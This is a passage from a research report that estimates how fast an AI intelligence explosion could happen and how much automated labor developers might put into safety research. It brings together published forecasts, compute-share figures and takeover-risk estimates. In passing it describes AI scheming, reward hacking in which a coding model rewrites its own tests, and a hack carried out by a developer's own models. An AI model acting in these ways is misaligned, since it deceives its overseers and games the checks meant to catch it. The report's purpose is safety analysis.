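The one-year results depend mostly on the guess about the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has been responsible for half of recent AI progress. To get three years of overall progress in one year from software alone, software must therefore improve six times as fast as usual, and to get ten years, 20 times as fast. Under their assumptions, there is a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is more than sixfold and a 17% chance that it is more than 20-fold. The full simulation gives almost the same probabilities, because the cases in which progress accelerates after the initial jump roughly offset those in which it slows down.

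The feedback loop matters much more for very short windows. Without it, the chance of getting three years of progress in four months would be about 21% instead of 41%.

Estimating the window's length from these speeds also requires a guess at how much progress separates the first automated researchers from superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by Greenblatt that six years' worth of progress might take a developer from 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as a person to 30 million superintelligent AIs that think 120 times as fast as a person. If reaching superintelligence requires six years' worth of progress, the chance that the window lasts less than a year is between 20% and 60%. If it requires only three, the chance is close to 60%.

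Other forecasters expect a faster takeoff. Davidson and Houlden calculate only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median scenario in the research behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project. Davidson and Houlden could be underestimating the speed because they hold computing power constant, when developers would probably still be adding chips. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems or make them safe, which could make their forecast too fast.

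### What could make the window longer

The dispute over computing power is about whether plentiful labor can make up for scarce experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured how much the companies increased their computing power per employee as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. This measure is called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra labor can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, computing power eventually limits progress however much labor there is.

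Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which favors an intelligence explosion. But the largest models had grown, so an experiment at close to full scale had become more expensive even as each unit of computing power got cheaper. When they counted full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

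Neither result is secure. Both use only 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for how much computing power each company used for research. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This implies that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

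Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, so researchers may be able to learn a lot from small experiments. They also expect plentiful AI labor to make experiments more productive by catching errors before a run starts and stopping it once the result is clear. But Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

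The window might be short even if computing power is scarce. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula in which labor and computing power are moderately hard to substitute for each other. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster, which would still allow a year of progress at the normal pace to happen in 12 days.

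Training time could be a firmer limit, because the AIs can't use a new model until its training run ends. In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling already takes less than the three months that a large run can last. From then on, either training runs must get shorter or the improvements must come from methods that don't require a new run. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a developer could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. When Davidson and Houlden added this tradeoff to their simulation, the chance of compressing three years of progress into one barely changed.

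That result assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter. Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that they probably can't. He studies what he calls the generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. He illustrates its importance with an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. These times add up to four years, at which point the AIs would be infinitely fast.

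Suppose instead that every trip around the loop takes at least three months. The doublings then settle at four a year, a 16-fold improvement annually. Ord proves that if there is any minimum generation time, growth can't become infinite in finite time, however large the improvement from each trip. He considers a minimum very likely, because even the quickest loops, in which an AI rewrites its own tools within seconds, improve only a small part of what makes a good researcher. With a minimum, progress would speed up as AI took over the research, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off.

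Progress in the steady phase could still be very fast. Ord notes that if automation made AI research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. Six years of progress would then take about seven months. A minimum generation time makes a window of days or weeks much less likely, but it doesn't guarantee one of several years.

Scarce data might slow some abilities more than others. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI can learn from its own attempts because a computer can check the answers quickly, but in biology the feedback often comes from slow and expensive experiments. AI could therefore far surpass people in a few fields long before it does so in nearly all fields, which would lengthen the window.

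People could also choose to slow down. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies commit to staying below a set pace, such as five times the recent rate of software progress, unless they have certain protections in place. At that pace, with no new chips, six years of overall AI progress would take about two years and five months.

### Evidence of acceleration so far

AI seems to be improving faster than it was a few years ago. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. According to Chan and colleagues, this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures of AI ability and found that three began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on unusual programming problems on which a model gets five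 attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

This is only weak evidence that the feedback loop has begun. At about the time reasoning models appeared, developers used more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, and let models use more computing power to answer each question. Either change could have sped up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI suggests that the fourth measure may have stayed on its old trend because recent training hasn't focused on problems of that kind.

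The direct effect of AI on research is still small compared with what the forecasts assume for full automation. In August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had probably made its research less than twice as fast, which is below even the lowest initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, at which AI could keep speeding up its own progress even if developers stopped adding people and chips. They think newer systems are probably getting close.

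Better measurements would help, but Ord shows that they could not settle the matter in advance. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, growth could keep accelerating like this indefinitely without becoming explosive, in the sense of heading for infinity within a fixed time. Whether it becomes explosive depends on how AI research behaves at levels of ability that no system has reached. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, since progress can't speed up as abruptly if each generation takes months.

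## What share of the labor would go to safety

A developer could run millions of automated researchers for a year and get little safety research if it assigned nearly all of them to other work. Developers control the safety share more directly than any other factor in the formula, but there is little evidence of what that share is. The best public figure is about 6%, Anthropic's estimate for a single week in July 2026.

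### What developers have promised and disclosed

OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it set up its superalignment team. It said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never received anything close to 20%.

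Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk. The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not to what it would buy later. If the company's computing power tripled every year, about as fast as its spending has recently grown, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 0.7% of the total by mid-2026. In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the commitment differently, as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. That version isn't tied to the 2023 amount, but "safety efforts" could include much more than research on superintelligence.

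Outsiders have tried to estimate the share from what companies publish. One count used a language model to sort the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share of the output was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. But Anthropic puts much of its safety research on a separate blog, which the count did not include, and DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main language models. The count also gave a short post the same weight as a paper that took a year. The biggest problem is that companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models, so even a perfect count of publications would miss most capabilities research and overstate safety's share.

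Better evidence has to come from the companies' own records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers report how they allocate computing power, how much of their research AI does, and how well they oversee it. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) Anthropic's finding that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20 went to safety research.

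Anthropic called this a conservative estimate. It left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the chips that run safety classifiers (models that screen for dangerous uses). The company also pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so safety may get more than 6% of its researchers' effort. But 6% is a share of research computing power only, so safety research must get a smaller share of all Anthropic's chips, many of which serve customers.

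Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, which two news reports explain differently. According to IT之家, safety research got about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research. If that is right, Anthropic already gives safety a larger share of its AI labor than of its total research computing power. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes the 12% as the share of all research computing power that went to AI-driven research. The formula needs safety's share of AI labor, which the 12% would provide only if IT之家 is right.

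An outside check of the computing power allocated to safety might have settled such questions. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organization Apollo Research wrote in November 2026 that such a check was planned for the most extensive independent assessment so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but was dropped partway through. They don't say who dropped it or why.

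METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, spending about 11 weeks working with internal data and interviewing staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic's capabilities are growing, but only the company's own estimate of how much computing power it gives to safety.

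### What counts as safety research

The share depends heavily on what counts as safety work, because a lot of work makes AI both safer and easier to sell. One example is work on reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat on its training tasks. A coding model might rewrite the tests that check its code. Customers don't want a coding assistant that does this, so even a developer that cared nothing about safety would try to fix it. If a developer spends 6% of its research computing power on work that helps only safety and another 14% on reward hacking and similar faults, it could honestly report a safety share of either 6% or 20%.

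In an online discussion about whether safety research could keep up with capabilities, Greenblatt assumed for the sake of argument that a company devotes 5% of its resources to reducing the risk of AI taking over. This definition is narrow because it excludes related work that the company would do anyway for commercial reasons. For example, if reward hacking were spoiling its training runs, the company would fix them mainly with other resources, though some of the 5% might go toward that work. The 5% applies to both staff time and computing power until human labor no longer matters. The figure is close to Anthropic's.

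The narrow definition shows how much a company spends on problems that the market won't solve. Companies have a commercial incentive to fix faults that customers notice, but a much weaker one to fix faults that stay hidden, such as scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. A company could report a large safety share under a broad definition and spend nearly all of it on the visible faults. But the narrow definition leaves out commercial work that would help make later systems safe.

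People who want to limit capabilities research define it broadly for another reason. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that a definition has to work even when companies reframe their projects to avoid a limit. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They still prefer to exempt some activities, partly so that companies can use the rest of their computing power to improve safety, although the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does.

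### How developers might use AI workers

Today's share is only a rough guide to the window, when a developer might have thousands of times as much research labor to assign. Every major company plans to use AI to make AI safe. But none had committed to a figure for how much AI labor it would move to safety during the window, according to a 2026 interview with Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who used to make grants for technical safety research. She thinks the window could last a year or less, which would leave little time to agree on a figure. Alignment would also have to compete for the labor with defenses against biological weapons and cyberattacks, and with work on helping political institutions adapt.

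One reason to expect a low share is that companies already assign most of their thousands of human researchers to capabilities. Critics ask why companies don't put most of these researchers on safety now, if it will make sense to do so with automated researchers later. A company with a rival a few months behind can argue that it has to keep improving its models to stay ahead. It will be able to make the same argument once it has automated researchers, when falling behind could be even more harmful to it.

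Companies could reply that today's systems aren't dangerous enough to justify such a change, and that they will change their priorities when the danger is closer. Some events in 2026 support this. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that a hack carried out by OpenAI's own models was the first security incident that Altman had felt "very viscerally". In the same week in July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, in a statement that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

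So far, these statements are evidence only that frightening incidents change what companies say, not how they use their chips. Anthropic's 6% figure covers one week, so it can't show a trend. The company expects its measurements to change if developers coordinate to slow down, which fits the view that competition affects how it uses its resources. An incident might also raise the safety share without helping much with superintelligence, if the extra labor goes into preventing a repeat of that incident.

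A small share might be enough even if it never rises. If a developer always gives safety research 5% of its AI labor, the safety staff improves along with the capabilities staff whenever the AI workers become faster or more capable. Carlsmith's worry about AI-driven capabilities research outpacing human safety researchers then doesn't apply. Safety research could even advance relative to capabilities research if a shortage of computing power for experiments slows capabilities research more.

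Whether 5% of the labor is enough for safety research to keep up with capabilities research depends on how much work each needs. Greenblatt suggests comparing the labor needed to raise AI from one level of capability to the next with the labor needed to make the new AI as safe as the old one. With a 5% share, a developer does one unit of safety work for every 19 units of capabilities work, so safety keeps up if making the new AI that safe takes no more than a nineteenth of the labor that building it took. If it takes a tenth, the share has to be about 9%, and if it takes as much labor as building the AI, the share has to be half.

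Nobody has measured this ratio, and it could differ greatly from one level of capability to the next. Capabilities researchers can usually see whether a change has improved a model, while safety researchers may be looking for behavior that an AI is trying to hide. The amounts of labor the two fields need may also rise and fall together, because both learn from theory and small experiments. If those methods work badly, progress is slow in both fields. A developer that gives safety a fixed share of its labor would then gain less from a slow takeoff than the extra time suggests.

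How a company spends its share could matter as much as the share's size. Greenblatt considered a company that spends 5% on safety and has AI capable enough to take over all its safety work. He guessed that even if the AI weren't scheming, the company would have a 20% chance of failing to make it fit for the job if it used the 5% well. He put the chance at about 60% with the choices he expected companies to make, partly because the safety team might never seriously attempt the handover. He later called the 60% too pessimistic but didn't settle on another number.

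### What could raise the share

A binding commitment would need a figure that outsiders could check. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and other uses, and publish the totals perhaps every two weeks. Each report would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as other uses, and an outside auditor would verify it. To deter false reports, companies would first include the figures in the safety framework that a California law requires of them. Later, the figures would move to financial disclosures or come under direct regulation. Dean and Larsen think that a company under pressure could defeat the basic method, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

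An error of that size would be tolerable for a limit on capabilities research, which gets 66% of computing power in Dean and Larsen's made-up example. If the error means 6% of all computing power, it would be much too large for a minimum safety share, because research without capabilities benefits gets only 4% in the same example. Limiting capabilities research also doesn't guarantee more safety research. When the company in the example cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20%, the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, taking up 32 of the 46 percentage points freed.

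A government could therefore also require a minimum for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) mentions an AI Futures Project proposal to set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. Gan, an economist, modeled whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. In the model, taking it from customers does not delay capabilities. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs the exposure to risk at each level and makes customers wait longer for better AI.

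In Gan's main case, a rule that takes computing power from customers, and takes most heavily early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the rule lowers it to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research improves on these results by less than one percentage point, if at all. The size of these reductions depends on how much each unit of research improves safety, which Gan had to assume. Gan also tested rules that fix a constant safety share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Committing early made the results only slightly worse unless the safety work also advanced capabilities. This weakens one argument for waiting, that a company can't sensibly choose a share until it has automated researchers.

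The think tank IFP proposes that government officials specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move resources out of that research. Those resources could go to making further automation safer, but they could also go to spreading AI's benefits more widely, so the share going to safety might not rise.

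Tying capability limits to safety results might raise safety's share of the labor without setting a percentage. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each developer commit to capability limits and cross them only after reaching milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. A developer stuck at a limit would have a strong reason to put more workers on safety. Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in this one. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore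 keep making its models more capable in that stage without crossing a limit based on loss alone.

Outside funders could buy additional safety labor. If Anthropic spent $8 billion a year on AI workers, 5% of them would cost $400 million, which a government or a very large foundation could match. But the money might buy less during an intelligence explosion. Pistillo and colleagues point out that developers' most capable agents already work inside the companies. Prices would also rise if developers moved chips from customers to research, and outsiders would need access to the newest models to run many of the experiments. Some of the money might speed up capabilities research, since developers could spend their revenue from the funders on it.

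A leading developer could raise the share furthest by stopping capabilities research and spending its lead on safety. Six months at 100% would produce as much safety labor as ten years at 5% if the workforce stayed the same size. Amodei argues that time gained by slower development should go to safety research, and he thinks developers can build AI safely without a full pause. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

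Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. He thinks this even after accounting for what he calls companies' "nebulous plans" to accelerate safety research with AI. He favors pausing as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, he would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

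## Published estimates of the total, with a worked example

A developer's safety share fixes how much safety research it does for each unit of capabilities research. The total then depends on how much capabilities research it takes to get from the first automated researchers to superintelligence. Call that amount C, in researcher-years, and call the safety share s. Capabilities research gets the remaining 1 − s of the labor. By the time it has received C, the whole workforce has done C/(1 − s), and safety has received

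*safety labor = C × s/(1 − s)*

Nothing in the formula refers to the calendar. At a 5% share, safety receives C/19 whether the takeoff lasts an afternoon or a decade.

| Safety share | Safety labor | Length of the window, compared with no safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | C/19 | 1.05 times |
| 20% | C/4 | 1.25 times |
| 50% | C | 2 times |
| 95% | 19C | 20 times |

The last column assumes that progress slows in proportion to the labor taken away from capabilities, so a higher safety share both adds safety researchers and lengthens the window. Raising the share from 5% to 50% puts ten times as many researchers on safety and makes the window 1.9 times as long, so safety labor rises 19-fold.

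A fast takeoff allows more researcher-years of safety work if it is fast because there are many researchers than if it is fast because the remaining problems are easy. Suppose the problems are easy, and 200,000 automated researchers reach superintelligence in six months. They do 100,000 researcher-years of work, of which a 5% share for safety is 5,000. If the problems are a hundred times harder but there are 20 million researchers, the takeoff still lasts six months, and the same share is 500,000. Even then, six months may be too short for safety work that has to be done in sequence.

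In practice C isn't quite fixed. If researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for experiments, halving the capabilities workforce slows progress by less than half, so a higher safety share adds less time. If λ is the exponent on labor in the growth model, the window's length is proportional to 1/(1 − s)^λ, and safety labor is proportional to s/(1 − s)^λ. Davidson and Houlden's middle value for the effect of parallel labor was 0.3. At that value, raising the safety share from 5% to 50% lengthens the window by only 21%, and safety labor rises 12-fold instead of 19-fold.

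*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario in which half of all computing power goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety and the rest to customers. AI takes 18 months to get from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Quadrupling the computing power for capabilities research only doubles the pace. Gan, whose model uses the same AI Futures Project example, calculates that halving that computing power delays the finish by 4.1 months rather than 18. The delay is short partly because the developer's computing power doubles every six months, which soon makes up for the lost research. That growth also makes the extra months valuable for safety, because a constant 5% share provides about 70% more computing power over 22.1 months than over 18.

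Extra safety labor may not produce proportionally more findings, either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a formula in which half of the learning about safety continues at a fixed rate, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Raising that share 20-fold, from the usual 5% to 100%, then makes learning only 2.74 times faster. The formula is an assumption chosen to illustrate the paper's results with numbers, and nobody has measured the real relationship.

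### Estimates from a hundred researcher-years upwards

The few published estimates of the total range from about a hundred researcher-years to a hundred million. The lowest comes from Cotra's interview with 80,000 Hours. She thought automated safety research was most likely to fail because companies would never move much of their AI labor to it. In her example, a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very smart people might have only 100 of them working on safety. Over the 12 months she gave as a default window, they would do 100 researcher-years of work, a sixth of what the 600 human technical researchers counted in 2025 do in a year. She meant these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. The total depends heavily on the share of labor assigned to safety. At 5%, the same workforce would do 5,000 researcher-years over the same period.

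Lukas Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, approached the total differently in *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* (2023). He imagined a cautious coalition of developers with a lead of some months over its rivals. The coalition keeps up the pace until going further would be too dangerous, then stops capabilities research and puts everything into alignment until the rivals catch up. The safety share during the stop is 100%, where s/(1 − s) has no upper limit, so the total depends on the length of the lead and not on C.

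Finnveden assumed that 100 tokens from a language model do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's work. In his example, a model is trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023. The same chips could then generate about 23 million tokens a second, equivalent to 230,000 people thinking without a break. Each AI writes 50 tokens a second. He assumed that the 100 tokens are split into ten parallel streams of ten, so a line of thought moves five times as fast as a person's. Chips also run all day while people work about eight hours, which makes the AIs 15 times as fast overall. He concluded that each month of lead was equivalent to 15,000 researchers working for 15 months, or just under 19,000 researcher-years.

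That headcount looks too low by a factor of three. Finnveden allowed for the AIs' longer working day when he calculated their speed but not when he calculated the total. Allowing for it in both gives about 46,000 researchers. This error affects the total less than the size of the model does. If the coalition trained its model with 1,000 times as much computing power, in four months instead of twelve, it would have enough chips to run about 100 times as many copies. By Finnveden's count, each month of lead would then provide the work of 1.5 million researchers for 15 months, or 1.9 million researcher-years.

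He admitted that he had more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens a second, but it happens to agree with later work. It comes to 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day, and Epoch AI's 2025 median implies about 2.7 million. The plan is more fragile than the arithmetic, because a thief who copied the leader's models would wipe out the whole lead at once, and if the alignment methods depended on people checking the work, the research could go no faster than they could check it.

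### Greenblatt's estimate

The most detailed estimate is a comment Greenblatt wrote in September 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025) had defended the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligence built with anything like present techniques. Some commenters on the post discussed whether the book's argument would still hold after AIs had done a great deal of alignment research.

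Greenblatt divided the problem at the point when AI becomes "deferable", his term for capable enough that people could hand it all safety work. This requires more capability than fully automating AI research, but perhaps less than beating top experts at nearly everything. He kept the safety share at 5% throughout.

For the first stage he supposed that deferable AI would arrive in late 2030, five years after he was writing. During the first three years AI would not speed up research much. In late 2028 it would reach the point of tripling the research labor, a year later it would code better than any person, and a year after that it would be deferable. He guessed that safety research would go 2.5 times as fast as normal, on average, in the fourth year and four times as fast in the fifth. The five calendar years would therefore contain

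*3 + 2.5 + 4 = 9.5 effective years*

An effective year is what the safety field would get done in a year without help from AI. If the field stayed at 600 technical researchers, 9.5 effective years would come to 5,700 researcher-years, about twice what the field had done by 2025. Greenblatt expected the field to grow, so his total would be somewhat higher. Two thirds of the total comes from the final two years, when researchers could study AIs much closer to the ones they were worried about.

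For the second stage, Greenblatt supposed that deferable AI would run at about 40 times human speed and that 5% of the workforce would be more than 100,000 agents. He then asked whether they could do 20 serial years of work before AI improved by a further three standard deviations. If the unit is the spread among human experts, that is the gap between an average expert and the best in about 700. He assumed that this much work would be enough to find an alignment method that would keep working as AI improved. That is a guess about how much work is needed, separate from the guess about how much the agents could do.

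At 40 times human speed, 20 serial years of safety research would take half a calendar year. Greenblatt thought it about 65% likely that AI would gain the three standard deviations sooner than that, so by this first estimate the research would probably not be finished in time.

But the safety workforce would also improve during the race. Greenblatt guessed that making AIs one standard deviation better would be worth as much as making them three times faster, and that two standard deviations would be worth as much as making them ten times faster. Under those guesses, if capability rose steadily, safety research would win as long as gaining the three standard deviations took more than about 0.05 years, or 18 days.

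His figure assumes that the researchers benefit from each improvement immediately. Suppose their effective speed rises smoothly, by a factor of √10 for every standard deviation. It passes through roughly 3 and 10 and ends a little above 30. The average over the period is

*(31.6 − 1) / ln 31.6 ≈ 8.9*

and half a year divided by 8.9 is 0.056 years, close to what Greenblatt wrote. If the better AIs arrive in three equal steps instead, with factors of 1, 3 and 10, the average is only 4.7, and the work takes 0.107 years, or 39 days. Steps are probably nearer the truth, given how long training runs take.

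In either version, most of the 20 years comes from counting better thinking as faster thinking. At 40 times human speed, AIs would do only 2.2 serial years of work in 0.056 years, and the adjustment for better thinking adds the other 18. The factor of 40 is also higher than the 15 to 30 serial years per calendar year implied by Greenblatt's 80,000 Hours interview. At those speeds, the unimproved AIs would need eight to sixteen months rather than six.

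The workforce is also large. A hundred thousand agents at 40 times human speed are equivalent to 4 million people, and if they are 5% of the developer's total, the whole workforce is equivalent to 80 million. That is four times the central figure from Chan and colleagues, and eight times what Greenblatt's interview implied for 2029 or 2030 if each of his top researchers counts as ten ordinary ones.

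Greenblatt put the chance that aligned deferable AI could keep its successors aligned at maybe 80%. He was more worried about the stage before that. He thought deferable AI had about a 40% chance of scheming by default, which might fall to 15% with well-directed safety work and to 25% with the choices he expected companies to make. He guessed that the chance of failing to make an AI that wasn't scheming fit for the handover was 20% with ideal choices and 60% with the expected ones. He combined these into a risk of failing at this stage of about 25% with ideal choices and about 70% with the expected ones. The 70% is correct, since 0.75 × 0.4 gives a 30% chance of success, but the 25% should be 32%, since 0.85 × 0.8 gives 68%. Multiplying these chances of success by the 80% for the second stage gives a chance of getting through both stages of about 54% with ideal choices and 24% with the expected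 ones.

He didn't want anyone to rely on these numbers. He called the requirement of 20 serial years "one really stupid guess" and said that steady progress in standard deviations was probably the wrong assumption. He also thought the real situation was mostly better than the calculation suggested, because developers might slow down or follow plans that didn't involve handing over to AI.

### Objections in the same discussion

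The long comment was a reply to Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Greenblatt had asked earlier whether the book's argument covered a case in which 1 million AIs, somewhat smarter than people, had each spent 100 years on alignment. Habryka answered that developers were very unlikely to get that much work out of AI without slowing down substantially first. He later noticed that Greenblatt's estimate was for 100,000 AIs working for 20 years each, which is one-fiftieth as much work.

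Greenblatt replied that the two figures had different purposes. He gave the million AIs as an example of a situation clearly beyond current techniques and understanding. The smaller figure was perhaps his best guess at how much labor would remove most of the risk by a given level of capability. He added that his estimate of how much labor alignment requires could be off by a factor of 50. Habryka still disagreed with the smaller figure but no longer found it obviously impossible.

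Greenblatt's own inputs support Habryka on the larger figure. A hundred thousand agents at 40 times human speed do 4 million researcher-years of work in a year. At that rate, the smaller total of 2 million takes six months and the larger total of 100 million takes 25 years. Allowing for improvement in the AIs, by an average factor of 8.9, shortens the 25 years to almost three. Finishing in three or four months would also require a safety workforce ten times as large.

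Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, objected to the 60% before Greenblatt withdrew it. He argued that capabilities research would by then also depend on good judgment about work that is hard to check. Since Greenblatt had assumed for this step that the AI wasn't scheming, Shah saw no reason for it to succeed at capabilities research but fail at safety research. Greenblatt thought that capabilities researchers would still get clearer feedback, because a scheming AI tries to avoid detection. Shah answered that a lot of safety research doesn't require a real schemer. For example, researchers can test safeguards on models they have trained or instructed to misbehave. Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, doubted that such progress would necessarily reduce the risk from scheming.

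Greenblatt and Shah also disagreed about how likely safety and capabilities research are to succeed or fail together. Greenblatt pointed out that a 10% chance of safety research alone going badly wrong would add about 10% to the risk of takeover, even if capabilities research alone were equally likely to go wrong. Shah expected the two to succeed or fail together, which would make both of these cases rare. The s/(1 − s) formula is closer to Shah's view because it counts an hour of AI labor as worth the same in either field.

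Lifland's objection concerned C itself. If the amounts of labor that the two fields need rise and fall together, the takeoffs that supply the most safety labor tend to be the ones that need the most, so takeoff speed would less often change whether there is enough. Lifland concluded that Greenblatt's 80% should be more extreme, in whichever direction the typical case points. Greenblatt mostly accepted the connection but gave a counterexample. If intelligence has a small, simple core that researchers could find largely from first principles, takeoff would be fast and alignment would be hard.

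The table shows the product of each person's inputs, using 600 people for the human field. Finnveden's figures are per month of lead.

| Estimate | Safety workforce | Calendar time | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 100 human-equivalents | 12 months | 100 |
| Greenblatt, before deferable AI | 600 people with growing help from AI | 5 years | 5,700 |
| Finnveden, chips of 2023 | 15,000 AIs at 15 times human speed | 1 month | 19,000 |
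| Finnveden, larger model | 1.5 million AIs at 15 times human speed | 1 month | 1.9 million |
| Greenblatt, after deferable AI | 100,000 AIs at 40 times human speed | 6 months | 2 million |
| Greenblatt's earlier example | 1 million AIs for 100 years each | Not stated | 100 million |

### A worked total

None of these estimates covers the workforce through a whole takeoff, but this report's own calculation below does. It combines two results from Chan and colleagues (the starting workforce of 20 million researchers and the growth model's nine doublings in 17 months) with a constant safety share of 5%.

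At the start, 1 million of the 20 million researchers work on safety. In the growth model, the workforce doubles whenever software quality doubles, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Each doubling therefore contains 2 × 0.76, or 1.52, times as much labor as the last. If the workforce grows smoothly within a doubling, its average size during the first is 1/ln 2, or 1.44, times its starting size. The first doubling lasts 4.5 months, so the nine together contain

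*(1/ln 2) × (4.5/12) × (1.52^9 − 1) / (1.52 − 1) ≈ 44*

times what the starting workforce would do in a year. For safety that is 44 million researcher-years.

| Doublings | Calendar time | Safety researcher-years | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to third | 10.5 months | 2.6 million | 6% |
| Fourth to sixth | 4.6 months | 9.2 million | 21% |
| Seventh to ninth | 2.0 months | 32.2 million | 73% |

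Nearly three quarters of the labor arrives in the last two months. By the end, the developer has the equivalent of 10 billion researchers, about 500 million of them working on safety. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. In this calculation, the workforce does so in about 16 months. Its growth of nearly 80-fold a year is within the range of recent falls in the price of a given level of AI performance, which Chan and colleagues put at between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. However, cheaper chips account for part of those falls and would not help here.

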